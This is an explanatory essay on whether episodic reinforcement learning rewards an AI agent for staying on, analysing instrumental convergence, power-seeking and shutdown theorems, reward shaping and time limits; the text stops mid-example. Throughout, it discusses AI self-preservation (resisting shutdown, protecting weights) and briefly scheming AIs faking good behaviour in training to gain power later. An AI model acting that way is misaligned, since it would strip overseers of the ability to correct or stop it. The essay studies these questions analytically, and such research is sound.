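# Why self-continuity rarely pays off in episodic reinforcement learning training

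## The claim that staying on is always rewarded

Reinforcement learning trains artificial intelligence (AI) systems by trial and error. A system attempts a task, a scoring rule rates the attempt, and the training program adjusts the system to make highly rated behaviour more likely. Engineers have trained game-playing programs and robots this way, and now use it to teach language models to write code and operate other software. A system that takes actions to complete a task is called an agent. Its self-continuity, or staying on, is its continued operation.

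Writers on AI safety often list staying on alongside resources and information, as something useful for almost any goal. The list suggests a conclusion about training:

1. Some means help with nearly every goal.
2. Training strengthens whatever pays. If a means pays in every training task, no task teaches the agent to give it up.
3. An agent that has relied on a means throughout training may come to value it intrinsically, which is to say that it pursues the means even where doing so serves no further goal.
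4. Staying on is such a means. It helps with nearly every goal, and it pays in every training task.
5. So training may well produce agents that value staying on for its own sake.

The steps come from different writers who were addressing different questions. Step 4 combines a claim about usefulness with a claim about training, and the literature on useful means supports the claim about usefulness far better than the one about training.

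### Where the list comes from

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies, which he called drives, unless someone explicitly counteracted them. These drives include improving oneself, protecting one's goals from change, protecting oneself from harm, and acquiring resources. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, illustrated self-protection with a chess robot. The robot can't play chess once it is turned off, so any action that lets this happen scores very low by its own standard, and it will act to prevent being turned off. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, argued that the same goal would lead the robot to copy itself, since more copies can play more chess.

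In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) generalized the list into the thesis of instrumental convergence. He wrote that some means raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so intelligent agents of many kinds will probably pursue them. His five examples were self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive", since people file their tax returns to avoid trouble that would spoil their other plans, and nobody supposes that they feel a drive to do it.

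Bostrom's argument for self-preservation assumes that the agent has a final goal that reaches some way into the future. If the agent still exists later, it can often help achieve that goal then, so it has a reason now to survive. A robot whose only goal is to fetch one cup of coffee has a reason to survive until the coffee arrives, but not afterwards.

The mathematical work on these ideas supports this claim less than one might expect. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) set out to give Omohundro's drives a formal basis, but their proof is about resources. In their model, extra resources never hurt, because they only widen the choice of actions, and they help whenever the best plan includes an action that requires them. The introduction attaches a condition to self-preservation: a machine built to maximise paperclips has an incentive to preserve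 itself if it predicts that the universe would contain fewer paperclips without it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) does cover shutdown, but for agents that already behave optimally, and it leaves agents produced by learning to future work.

Philosophers have disputed the thesis. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to ask what agents with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. He did find a bias toward preserving one's desires, as Bostrom had conjectured, and another toward choices that leave less to chance. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, challenged arguments that use the thesis to conclude that AI systems will seek power.

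Even if Bostrom is right, his thesis describes an agent that already has a goal and can work out how being off would hinder it. Step 4 is also a claim about training, where the agent may not yet have a settled goal and a scoring rule selects its behavior. A means such as staying on can be useful to a trained agent with long-range plans even if it never affected the agent's score during training.

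### The objection from evolution

In Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador rejected the comparison between AI and living things behind worries about self-protecting machines. They argued that animal intelligence emerged under natural selection because it helped organisms survive and spread, so even the simplest creatures have a survival instinct deep in their nervous systems. In their view, AI systems have no such history and needed no such instinct, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. The philosopher Maarten Boudry recently revived the objection in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)* (2026). According to the summary in Human Progress, *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, instrumental convergence relies too heavily on the analogy with evolved organisms,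 while properly designed AI systems have conditional goals under outside control.

The standard answer is that an agent can value survival only as a means to another goal. Bostrom had already granted that designers might build an agent that places no final value on its own survival, but he argued that such an agent could still care about surviving in order to get something else done. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) attributes this incentive in rational agents generally to maximising expected utility, not to a built-in instinct. Geoffrey Hinton repeated the argument when a journalist asked him whether a chatbot has a survival instinct, as recounted in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026).

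This reply to LeCun and Zador works, because a system with no survival instinct could still have a reason to survive. But the reply does not consider another use for their comparison with evolution. An animal that died before breeding left no offspring, so natural selection favored survival to breeding age in every generation. Whether reinforcement learning also favors survival depends on how training works. If it does, that supports step 4 independently of Bostrom's thesis.

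### How reinforcement learning works

An episode is one training attempt at a task, such as a game of chess or thirty seconds of walking for a robot. During the episode, the agent repeatedly observes its situation and acts, and at some or all of these steps the scoring rule assigns a number, called the reward. Many tasks give a single reward at the end, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A rollout is the record of everything the agent observed, did and received.

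The return is the total reward that training credits to an action. If the rewards after the action are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the usual formula is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. A γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

When an episode ends, the training program resets the environment and begins the next attempt, whether the last one went well or badly. In a board game, for example, the pieces go back to their opening squares, and an agent that lost still plays the next game.

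Learning happens in the policy update. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and in a neural network it is encoded in a large collection of numbers called weights. A common form of update is

θ ← θ + α · A · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the weights, α for the size of the step, and π(a | s) for the probability of taking action a in situation s. The last factor, starting with ∇, is the direction to move the weights to make the action more likely. A is the advantage, which measures how much better the attempt scored than a baseline. If an agent attempts the same task four times and scores 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the baseline is the average of 0.5, the two successes have an advantage of +0.5 and the two failures −0.5. The update makes the actions in the successes more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all four attempts had scored 1, every advantage would be zero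 and this update would not change the weights.

None of this requires the agent to want reward. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, compares reward to a learning rate set separately for each piece of data, because it determines how strongly an experience changes the network. He writes, "Reward chisels circuits into the AI". On this view, we should ask whether a behaviour was present in the attempts that scored above the baseline and absent from the others.

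Omohundro's chess robot protects itself because he gave it a goal about all the chess it might ever play and put its plug within reach. When a chess program is trained in episodes, each game is one episode. It ends at checkmate whether the program wins or loses, and the board is reset. No legal move affects the power supply. The program can become far stronger than any human player without any of its updates depending on its staying on.

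### How a means can become an end

According to Step 3, a means may become something the agent values for its own sake. An ordinary mechanism partly explains how this could happen. Many learners keep a running estimate of the reward they expect from each situation, and they update each estimate using the one for the next situation, without working out again where the reward comes from.

Suppose an agent must pick up a key and then open a door, and only opening the door earns a reward, which is 1. Both estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each update moves an estimate halfway toward its target. The target for the situation before the key is 0.9 times the current estimate for holding the key, and the target for holding the key is the reward for opening the door. In the first episode, the estimate for holding the key rises to 0.5, but the estimate for the earlier situation stays at zero because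 its target was still zero when the agent picked up the key. In the second episode, the estimate for the earlier situation rises to 0.225 and the estimate for holding the key rises to 0.75.

Now the designer removes the reward at the door. In the third episode, the estimate for the situation before the key still rises again, from 0.225 to 0.45, because the learner is using a stored value that is out of date. Further episodes correct this, and both estimates fall toward zero. Step 2 depends on this kind of correction, which can remove the stored value of a means that no longer leads to reward, but doesn't occur if the means always leads to reward.

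A stored number is still some way from an intrinsic value. In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) tries to explain how an agent could get from one to the other. He expects that future general-purpose systems, early in training, will learn values closely tied to the strategies that earn high reward, such as curiosity, gaining access to more tools and stockpiling resources. He has called such values "convergent final goals". His examples do not include survival. He may have left it out by chance, but an agent can acquire and use tools and resources within a task, and it is less obvious that it can use its own continuation that way.

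Ngo's account leaves step 3 open. He defines strategies as having only instrumental value and says that agents typically discard them once they stop being useful, which suggests that an agent would drop survival when it no longer helps. But he also doubts that anyone can sort motivations cleanly into means and ends, and he notes that an agent can save effort by "caching" an instrumental goal and pursuing it by default. A commenter replied that an ideal agent would never lose track of which of its goals are means, though humans do. Ngo agreed that such drift is probably part of the explanation, but he put more weight on another process, in which an agent changes its vague values while trying to define them better. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* likewise treats instrumentally convergent goals as one of several hypotheses about what training leaves behind. Step 3 is plausible for some means and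 some learners, but nobody has established it as a general law, and it can apply only if training rewarded the means in the first place.

### Four things that can continue

For software, "staying on" can mean at least four things. Suppose a company sets a language model agent to fix a failing test in a software project. The agent reads the code, keeps notes in a file, makes changes and submits a patch.

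| What "self" refers to | How it can end | What goes on |
|---|---|---|
| The current run: the one process at work on this repair | The agent submits its patch and the process exits | The notes, the weights and the company's line of models |
| Its memory: the notes, and anything else that a later run can read | Someone deletes the notes halfway through the repair | The run, now relying on the code alone, with the same weights, in the same line |
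| The weights: the numbers that encode the policy | The company swaps in an updated version between two of the agent's steps and erases the old numbers | The run, with its notes, under the new version, and the line |
| The line of models: this version and its successors | The company gives up developing new versions | The run, the notes and the existing weights |

Training treats the four very differently. *Breaking down the training/deployment dichotomy* points out that a model's parameters, or weights, change during training and often stay fixed once the model is in use. Any effective training update therefore replaces the old weights, and good attempts lead to this as surely as bad ones. The run ends when the work is done, so an agent that finishes its repairs quickly also has short runs. One set of weights can serve many runs at once, so the end of any single run is a small loss by most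 standards. Bostrom allowed for this, writing that preserving one particular implementation need not matter much for software that can easily make exact duplicates of itself.

Evidence for one row of the table is not evidence for the others, though the rows are easy to confuse. If an agent keeps its process alive until the patch is in, that tells us something about how it treats its current run, but not about whether it would protect its weights from an update or care what the company builds next year.

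### When training rewards continuity

For any of the four, training rewards continuity only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Some action available to the agent affects whether that self continues.
2. That effect raises the return.
3. The update registers the difference.

Any of the three conditions can fail for the coding agent. The first fails if the agent works inside a sealed container and a separate program decides when to stop it, because nothing the agent does affects when it stops. The second fails if the agent can ask for another hour only after submitting a correct patch. The request prolongs the run, but the score is already fixed, and extra running time is worth only as much as the reward still available in it. The third fails if notes left for a later run raise that run's score but the update for the present run counts only the present score. (The philosopher Joe Carlsmith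 calls the span of consequences that updates are causally sensitive to the "incentivized episode", and it need not include the later run.) The third also fails if every attempt in a batch avoids an early stop equally well, because avoiding it then gives no attempt an advantage over the others.

Some tasks do reward an agent for staying on. Suppose that one careless command uses up all the machine's memory and kills the process before the agent can submit. Attempts that include the command score 0, while some attempts without it score 1, so the update steers the agent away from it. Video games have the same structure. Turner and colleagues mention that avoiding virtual death in Atari games helps an agent finish the game, and also helps an agent whose reward comes from curiosity. In these cases, training rewards the continuity of the current run until the task is complete. It doesn't reward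 keeping the weights or the line of models going.

Step 4 is false as worded, because staying on earns no reward in chess. A defender of the argument could still make a weaker claim, that staying on is rewarded in some tasks and makes no difference in the rest. No task would then discourage it, and whatever value the agent has stored could persist. Whether this version holds depends on how often continuity is rewarded, which of the four selves is involved, and whether other tasks penalise an agent for carrying on too long.

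Even if it fails too, the conclusion in step 5 could be true for other reasons. An agent might finish training with a long-term goal, understand that someone can switch it off, and decide to protect itself, as Bostrom describes, even though no update had ever favoured self-protection. Survival would then be a means to its goal, but the drift that worries Ngo could start from there. His post also describes a system whose fondness for tools and resources grows into a general aim of gaining power over the world, and a system with that aim would presumably also want to stay on.

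Language models may also pick up self-preserving behaviour from the human writing they first learn from, most of it by people who wanted to go on living. In *Existential Indifference*, Mao (2026) suggests that the self-preserving behaviour of current models in experiments is most likely a pattern inherited from that text, rather than one the models derived from first principles. This is conjecture, because Mao's experiments score the wording of model outputs and do not trace the behaviour to its origin. If the conjecture is right, a model could resist shutdown even if no reinforcement learning task had ever rewarded it for staying on.

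## When staying on raises an agent's return

Reinforcement learning can teach an agent to protect itself only if doing so raises the return. For many tasks, simple algebra shows whether it does, without an experiment. Here, "itself" means the current run. An agent's memory, its weights and the line of models it belongs to can all outlast an episode, but whether training can reward an agent for what happens to them later is a separate question.

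### The payoff of protecting the run

Suppose an agent can take a protective action, such as dodging an obstacle or disabling a timer. The run continues with probability p₁ if the agent takes the action and with probability p₀ if it doesn't. A run that continues can expect a further return of V. A run that stops gets D, which is often zero. The action costs c, either in penalties or in time that the agent could have spent on the task. The expected return is

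p₁V + (1 − p₁)D − c with the action, and

p₀V + (1 − p₀)D without it.

Subtracting one from the other gives the payoff of the action:

payoff = (p₁ − p₀) × (V − D) − c

In words, multiply the rise in the chance of continuing by the amount that continuing adds to the return, then subtract the cost.

In a hypothetical coding task, an uninterrupted attempt earns an average reward of 0.6, but 1% of episodes are interrupted and earn nothing. A protective action prevents half of these interruptions and reduces the reward by 0.01. It raises the chance of continuing by 0.005, so the expected return changes by 0.005 × 0.6 − 0.01 = −0.007, and training would steer the agent away from the action. The action would raise the expected return only if interruptions occurred in more than about 3.3% of episodes.

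Protecting itself can raise an agent's return if the agent can see an interruption coming and acts only then. In that case, the action raises the chance of continuing by 0.5 and increases expected return by 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.01 = 0.29. So an agent could learn to protect itself when it sees a threat, even in a task where always taking the precaution would lose reward. It would have to learn this from the one episode in a hundred in which the threat appears.

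Constant precaution would be hard to learn at these rates even if taking it never lowered the score. It would then raise the average score by 0.003. If each attempt scores either 1 or 0, luck alone would typically make the average of 50,000 attempts with the precaution differ from the average of 50,000 without it by about that much.

An agent that already has preferences makes a similar comparison. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can prevent a shutdown button from being pressed, leave the button alone, or try to press it. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are consistent and that it doesn't mind meddling with the button as such. The agent then reliably prevents the press if it prefers what would happen with the button unpressed, and tries to press the button if it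 prefers what would happen after a press. Survival has no special weight in the theorem. Thorstad adds that a request to shut down can change which outcome the agent prefers, because the request is evidence that carrying on would turn out badly.

### Four ways for a run to end

The payoff formula gives different answers depending on how a run can end.

| How the run ends | Effect of the action on the chance of continuing | V − D | Payoff |
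|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed time limit | None | Any | −c |
| Success, with a penalty for every step until then | Raises it | Negative | Negative |
| An early stop that the agent can avoid | Raises it | Positive | Positive if the gain exceeds c |
| A stop after the work is done and scored | Raises it | Zero | −c |

A robot whose episodes always last exactly 1,000 steps can't extend them, so any effort it spends trying is wasted.

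A penalty for every step gives an agent a reason to end the episode early. Suppose a robot in a maze loses 1 point per step until it finds the exit. If the exit is fifty steps away and a pit that also ends the episode is three steps away, the best policy is to jump into the pit, unless the designer penalises the fall. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) cites a real case in which a game-playing agent learned to gain reward by dying on purpose before entering a level where points were at first harder to score.

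Training rewards continuity when an agent can avoid an early end to its episode. Hopper, a standard benchmark, is a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and a bonus for every step it stays "alive". The episode ends early if its body drops too low, so staying upright earns it more bonuses and more time to move forward. Longer episodes can also raise an agent's return when nothing threatens it. Thorstad describes a small grid world with coins to collect, in which standard agents often press a button that lengthens the episode because the extra steps let them reach another coin.

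The last row covers the coding agent that can ask for another hour only after submitting its patch.

The fallback claim is that staying on raises an agent's return in some tasks and makes no difference in the rest. This holds for a task only if protecting itself doesn't lower the agent's return there. If it does, training slightly discourages self-protection in two of the four cases, and a penalty per step can discourage it strongly.

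### Adding a constant to every reward

In the maze, the agent had an incentive to end the run because it lost a point for every step but none for ending. A designer can reverse this incentive by adding the same number to every reward in almost any task where the agent can end its own run.

Suppose a robot averages a reward of 0.7 per step and has 100 steps left. Continuing is worth 70 and stopping is worth 0. If we subtract 1 from every reward, continuing is worth −30, but stopping is still worth 0 because a stopped run receives no rewards. The robot's task and abilities haven't changed, but it now does best by ending the run instead of prolonging it. In general, adding a constant k to every reward changes the value of continuing relative to stopping (V − D) by k times the number of steps left, ignoring discounting.

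*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) analyzes a theoretical agent that knows exactly how its environment works and always picks the action with the highest expected return. The paper defines death as the point after which the agent observes nothing and takes no actions. In its framework, the probabilities of the agent's possible next observations can add up to less than 1, and the paper interprets the shortfall as the chance that the agent dies. It proves that the agent behaves as if death led to a permanent state with a reward of 0.

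Martin and colleagues prove that if rewards are never negative and the agent can still earn some by living, it avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Death is therefore the worst outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the usual choice, and the best when they lie between −1 and 0. They found this surprising because shifting or rescaling all rewards normally leaves an agent's behaviour unchanged, but here the reward for death stays at 0 while the others move. They suggest that designers might one day use this as a tripwire that makes an agent end itself if it becomes dangerously intelligent.

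They also studied an agent that has to learn how its environment works. As it keeps living, its estimate of the risk of dying on its actual path tends to zero, whatever the true risk is, because everything it has observed is consistent with its being safe. Episodic training avoids this problem because the training program records thousands of runs, including those that ended badly, and can learn from how those runs differ from the rest.

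The reversal also requires runs of unequal length. If every episode lasts exactly 100 steps, subtracting 1 from each reward lowers every return by 100 and leaves the ranking of attempts unchanged. Subtracting 1 also makes no difference in tasks with a single score at the end. Four attempts that scored 1, 1, 0 and 0 would now score 0, 0, −1 and −1, but the average also falls by 1, so the advantages are still +0.5 and −0.5. The ranking does change if the program shifts the scores of finished attempts but still records 0 for interrupted ones, because an interruption then scores as well as a success.

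Some working systems have accidentally rewarded agents for prolonging an episode. In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns from expert demonstrations, and a second network rewards it according to how closely its behaviour seems to match the expert's. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) distinguishes the "survival bias" that positive rewards encourage from the "termination bias" that negative rewards encourage.

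*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, traces such biases to implementations that wrongly assign a value of zero to the states where episodes end. In two of its tasks, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state and end the episode early. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so the agent should keep going in the first and end the episode early in the second. An algorithm biased toward long episodes does well on the first task and badly on the second. Someone who saw only the agent's behaviour might think it wanted to survive. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) describes a fix in which the algorithm learns a reward for the ended state, so that D no longer defaults to zero.

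### Running out of time

Time limits raise a related problem, since the training program has to decide how to treat a run that is cut off. A termination is an end that belongs to the task, such as checkmate or a fall, while a truncation is a cut-off from outside, such as a step limit. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) showed in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that confusing the two leads to poor policies and unstable training.

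The distinction matters most for learners that bootstrap, which means that they update each estimate using the one for the next situation, as in the example of the key and the door. While the run goes on, the target for each update is

r + γ × (the estimate for the next situation)

where r is the reward just received. At a termination the target is r alone, because no further reward is coming. The right target at a time limit depends on why the limit is there. In a race over a fixed time, nothing after the limit counts, so the target is again r alone. But engineers often cut episodes short only to restart the robot from a greater variety of situations. Pardo and colleagues argue that the learner should then go on bootstrapping at the cut-off, because a robot that was walking well would have gone on earning.

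Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for every step it stays on its feet, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. If it never falls, its return from any step is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. With bootstrapping, the target at the last step before the cut-off is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, so running out of time doesn't lower it. Without bootstrapping, the target is 1, the same as if the robot had fallen over.

Bootstrapping at a cut-off gives a stopped run the return expected from carrying on. If the estimates are accurate, V − D is then about zero, and an agent would gain nothing by postponing the cut-off. Pardo and colleagues recommend the same treatment for any early stop that does not come from the environment, which could presumably include an operator's decision to end a run.

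Their experiments with Hopper show how much this choice affects what an agent learns. In one, each episode lasted at most 300 steps, nothing after the limit counted, and the agent could observe how much time it had left. It learned to hop forward and then throw itself ahead just before time ran out, which the paper calls a "photo finish". If the simulation had continued, the robot would have fallen and the run would have ended. Because training gave no reward for being able to continue past the limit, the agent gave up that ability for a little extra distance.

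In another experiment, the agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps but bootstrapped at the cut-off. It learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. So bootstrapping can teach an agent to keep a run going for far longer than any episode it trained on. This agent had learned to keep a simulated body balanced, but no action in the simulation could affect the computer process running it.

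In the paper's "Last Moment" problem, an agent can wait in a safe state for no reward or jump into a trap, which gives a reward of 1 for the jump and −1 at every later step. If the agent knows how much time is left, the best policy is to wait until the final step and then jump. The episode ends before the agent receives any penalties, so extending it after the jump would reduce the agent's total reward.

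Other learning methods update after an episode ends, using its complete return without bootstrapping. An attempt that runs out of time gets whatever score the designers have chosen. If a coding agent scores 0 because it submitted nothing by the deadline, the update makes the actions in that attempt less likely, which favours working faster. Training could favour postponing the deadline only if the agent had managed to postpone it in some attempts.

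### Why most goals favour avoiding shutdown

The discussion so far covers one reward function at a time. Turner and colleagues asked what the best policies have in common across many reward functions in the same environment. They modeled the environment as a Markov decision process, a set of states with rules for how actions lead from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to every state. Shutdown is a terminal state, meaning that every action there leads straight back to it.

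The shutdown result concerns average-optimal policies, which achieve the highest possible average reward per step over an endless future. That average depends only on where the agent ends up, because any reward it collects on the way shrinks toward zero as a share of the total.

Suppose a robot must settle in one of three rooms or the off state, and these four options have rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 in some order. An average-optimal robot settles wherever the reward is 3. Only 6 of the 24 possible arrangements put the 3 on the off state, so the robot avoids being shut down in the other 18. With a thousand rooms, the off state would have the highest reward in only 1 of every 1,001 arrangements. The off state is as likely as any single room to have the highest reward, but choosing it means giving up all the rooms.

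The theorem generalises this count. For any reward function, we can rearrange its values among the states in every possible way. If the agent can settle in at least two states, at least as many of these arrangements favour settling elsewhere as favour settling in a given state. With three or more such states, the number favouring elsewhere can be strictly larger. Shutdown is a terminal state, which the agent can't leave, so to settle anywhere else it must avoid shutdown entirely. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man. If we keep the maze and the ghosts but replace the score with some other reward function, the best policy still tends to avoid immediate death, because staying alive leaves thousands of possible outcomes open.

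Turner's dissertation extends the theory beyond optimal policies to a wide range of decision-making procedures. Its introduction describes a possible future in which agents come to prioritise staying alive, gaining resources and forming coalitions because these actions "led to increased task performance on the training distribution". He calls the scenario implausibly specific and offers it only as an illustration, but it assumes that staying alive raised performance in training, which the theorems don't show.

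The theorem about shutdown rests on four assumptions, and ordinary episodic training often breaks them.

- *Shutdown is a state inside the model, and the agent can avoid it.* In most training tasks, the power supply lies outside the environment and no action affects it. Within the environment, many episodes end whatever the agent does. If every path leads to some terminal state, the theorem gives no reason to avoid ending as such. It implies only that most reward functions prefer some other ending to any particular one. A coding agent might avoid a crash that rules out submitting a patch, but it would have no reason to avoid submitting.
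- *The policy is optimal.* Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies in complex environments rarely are. An agent that has never tried to block a shutdown has had no chance to learn that doing so pays.
- *The horizon is very long.* An episode with a limit of 300 steps has no endless future to average over. Discounting shortens the horizon too. At γ = 0.9, a reward fifty steps away counts for about half of 1% of its face value. Some of the paper's other results hold at any discount rate, but they require symmetries in the environment that the authors describe as hard to satisfy.
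- *"Most" reward functions means most rearrangements.* Designers don't assign rewards by lot, and the paper concedes that they usually try to specify good ones. Reward functions that favour a prompt finish may be rare among all possible arrangements and common in practice.

Some tasks, including many video games, come close to meeting the first assumption. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that theorems of this kind are also limited by assuming an agent that maximises, or was trained to maximise, a discounted sum of rewards that arrive separately over time. That assumption may not describe agents in general well, but it usually fits reinforcement learning.

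### From counting goals to predicting behaviour

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried in 2023 to extend the argument to trained agents. In their model, as Thorstad explains it, an agent learns a reward function that makes it perform optimally in the states it visited during training. It then meets a new situation in which it can shut down or go on to other states it has never visited. Any learned reward function that favours shutdown can be altered by swapping the reward for the off state with the reward for an unvisited state that the agent can keep returning to. The altered function fits the training data equally well, and it favours staying on if the agent discounts the future only slightly. The more such states there are, the more swaps are possible. If all the functions that fit the training data are equally likely, the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

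*The Veto Variable* (2026) counts this among the formal results on power-seeking, but says nobody has settled whether the most advanced trained systems internally treat shutdown as undesirable. It also notes that Turner has since argued that trained policies don't optimise reward. Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. An agent that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably leave an albino snake alone too, even if it has never seen one, because it has learned something about theft. It may likewise apply what it has learned about requests to a request to shut down.

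Even if Krakovna and Kramar are right, their result doesn't support the claim that training rewards continuity. It concerns a choice the agent never faced in training. The agent avoids shutdown because training didn't determine how it would choose, and this can happen even if no update ever favoured staying on.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) makes a broader case against the theorem of Turner and colleagues. He raises three objections, none of which challenges the mathematics behind shutdown avoidance. One is that the theorem concerns avoiding shutdown, whereas the catastrophe people fear is AI systems seizing power over humanity. This objection matters less here because the subject is shutdown. The other two apply directly because they concern the step from counting reward functions to predicting what an agent will do.

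In one case, Thorstad replaces the off state with a region he calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely between its states but can never leave, and nothing happens there except harmless internal processes such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same method of counting states implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Perhaps agents really would enter, which would give designers an easy way to retire them. Or perhaps a sophisticated agent would realise that counting sheep forever is hardly different from being off. Thorstad sympathises with the second answer but points out that it undermines the original argument, because we could no longer infer much about what the agent prefers from the number of states.

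This is a good objection to using the count as a probability. The count depends on how a modeller divides the world into states. Also, a reward function that tracks events outside the machine would give every state in Dreamland about the same reward.

Thorstad also argues that rearrangements of an agent's values don't explain its behaviour. Suppose an agent values the off state at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. It will shut itself down, even though most rearrangements of those values would make it stay on. The rearrangements would matter if training could easily have produced them, but the model doesn't include any training. Thorstad compares this to a person deciding whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her. Swapping the values of the two outcomes on paper doesn't show that the person came close to being a robber.

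The theorem still shows that an arbitrary reward function will usually favour staying on if the agent is good at maximising average reward over a very long future and can avoid being shut down. A designer who wants such an agent to accept shutdown has to choose the reward function with that in mind. This result supports Bostrom's claim about agents that already have long-term goals. Whether a training task rewards an agent for keeping its run going depends instead on the values of p₁, p₀, V, D and c in that task.

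### Lingering near the finish

Designers often reward progress as well as success, because an agent that gets no reward until the end may learn slowly. With these extra rewards, an agent can get a higher return by staying close to the goal than by reaching it. The agent then prolongs the episode even though it faces no threat.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study this with a three-state example. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. From there it can reach an intermediate state, which is only a means to the goal and gives a reward of −1 per step. It can stay in the intermediate state indefinitely or move to the goal in one step. The goal gives a large reward M, and the agent then returns to the common state for another long wait.

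If M is 20 and the wait averages 100 steps, a full cycle takes about 102 steps and earns 19, or roughly 0.19 per step. Staying in the intermediate state earns −1 per step, the worst average possible. But a designer might mistakenly give a reward of 1 for being in the intermediate state, because reaching it is a sign of progress. A full cycle would then earn 21, or about 0.21 per step, while staying put would earn 1 per step. The agent that does best by these rewards stays in the intermediate state forever and never collects the prize again.

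Their first theorem makes the point general for this example. The value of a state is the reward that a good policy can expect from there on, compared with its average. They say that a reward function conflates reward and value if, apart from shifting and scaling, it equals

(1 − β) × (true reward) + β × (value)

for some β above 0. However small β is, if the prize is large enough and the wait long enough, the best policy under the mixed reward gets a true average of −1.

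Designers can make this mistake when they write a reward function, but it can also arise when a system learns one from human choices. People often choose options for what they will lead to. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but care about health, and a system that doesn't account for such reasons will learn to reward vegetables for their own sake. Marklund and colleagues show that a standard method of learning rewards from comparisons can confuse what people value for its consequences with what they value for itself.

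Agents have lingered in practice. The paper describes an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge using a learned reward function. The agent had to cross a ladder to get a key, and completing the level ended the game, so no further reward was available. The learned function rewarded states that looked promising, so the agent climbed to the top rung of the ladder and stayed there. In a boat race that rewarded hitting targets along the course, another agent drove in circles hitting the same targets and never finished the lap.

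Marklund and colleagues then apply the idea to shutdown in a thought experiment. Suppose people want an agent to shut down, and its reward function rewards steps toward shutdown as well as shutdown itself. For example, the agent gets 0.1 for every step it spends with its files saved and its programs closed, and 1 for switching itself off. If it switches off at once, its return is 1. If it has 50 steps, it can wait for 49 and switch off on the last, for a return of 5.9. With no time limit and γ = 0.99, waiting forever gives a return of 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10, so the agent never switches off. At γ = 0.8, waiting forever gives a return of only 0.5, so the agent switches off immediately.

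This agent is rewarded for being ready to shut down, and it keeps collecting that reward by staying on. The paper's description of the agent as treating self-preservation as an end in itself therefore seems too strong. Still, the example shows that an agent can have a reason to stay on even when its designers' only goal is for it to stop. A simple remedy in this case is to give the agent the 0.1 only once. Waiting then earns it nothing more, and the only reward left is the 1 for switching off.

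## Whether training can reward effects beyond the current episode

The payoff formula includes only the rewards that training credits to an action. Protecting an agent's memory, weights or line of models might lead to more reward in later episodes, but training would favour that protection only if some update depended on the later reward.

### Two meanings of "episode"

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later, Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is whatever natural unit the designers call an episode, such as a game of chess or a chatbot's conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the period after an action during which its consequences can affect training updates. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, no update can depend on anything that happens afterwards,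 so the incentivized episode can't be longer than six months and may be far shorter.

The intuitive episode often matches the period over which training rewards effects, since designers tend to give the reward at the end of the episode and then reset the environment. But the two can differ. Carlsmith points out that even if we call each word a language model predicts an episode, training can still encourage the model to prepare for later words. In the standard design, the model reuses its computation at one word when it predicts the words that follow, so errors on later words also change the earlier computation.

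An agent can learn goals that extend beyond the incentivized episode, even though the updates respond only to what happens within it. Carlsmith imagines an agent that earns reward for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes and learns to want as many coins as possible over all time. If it behaves the same during those ten minutes as an agent that wants coins only within them, the updates won't favour the shorter-term goal. An agent could come to care about its weights in the same way, even though no update had ever depended on what happened to them.

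### Why a plain update gives no credit for later episodes

In Carlsmith's example, each day is one intuitive episode. Every day, the agent can take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. An agent that always gives averages about 10 points a day, while one that always takes averages 1.

Today's reward is

R = 10g + k

where g is 1 if yesterday's agent gave and 0 if it didn't, and k is 1 if today's agent takes and 0 if it gives. Today's choice affects k, but it can't affect g.

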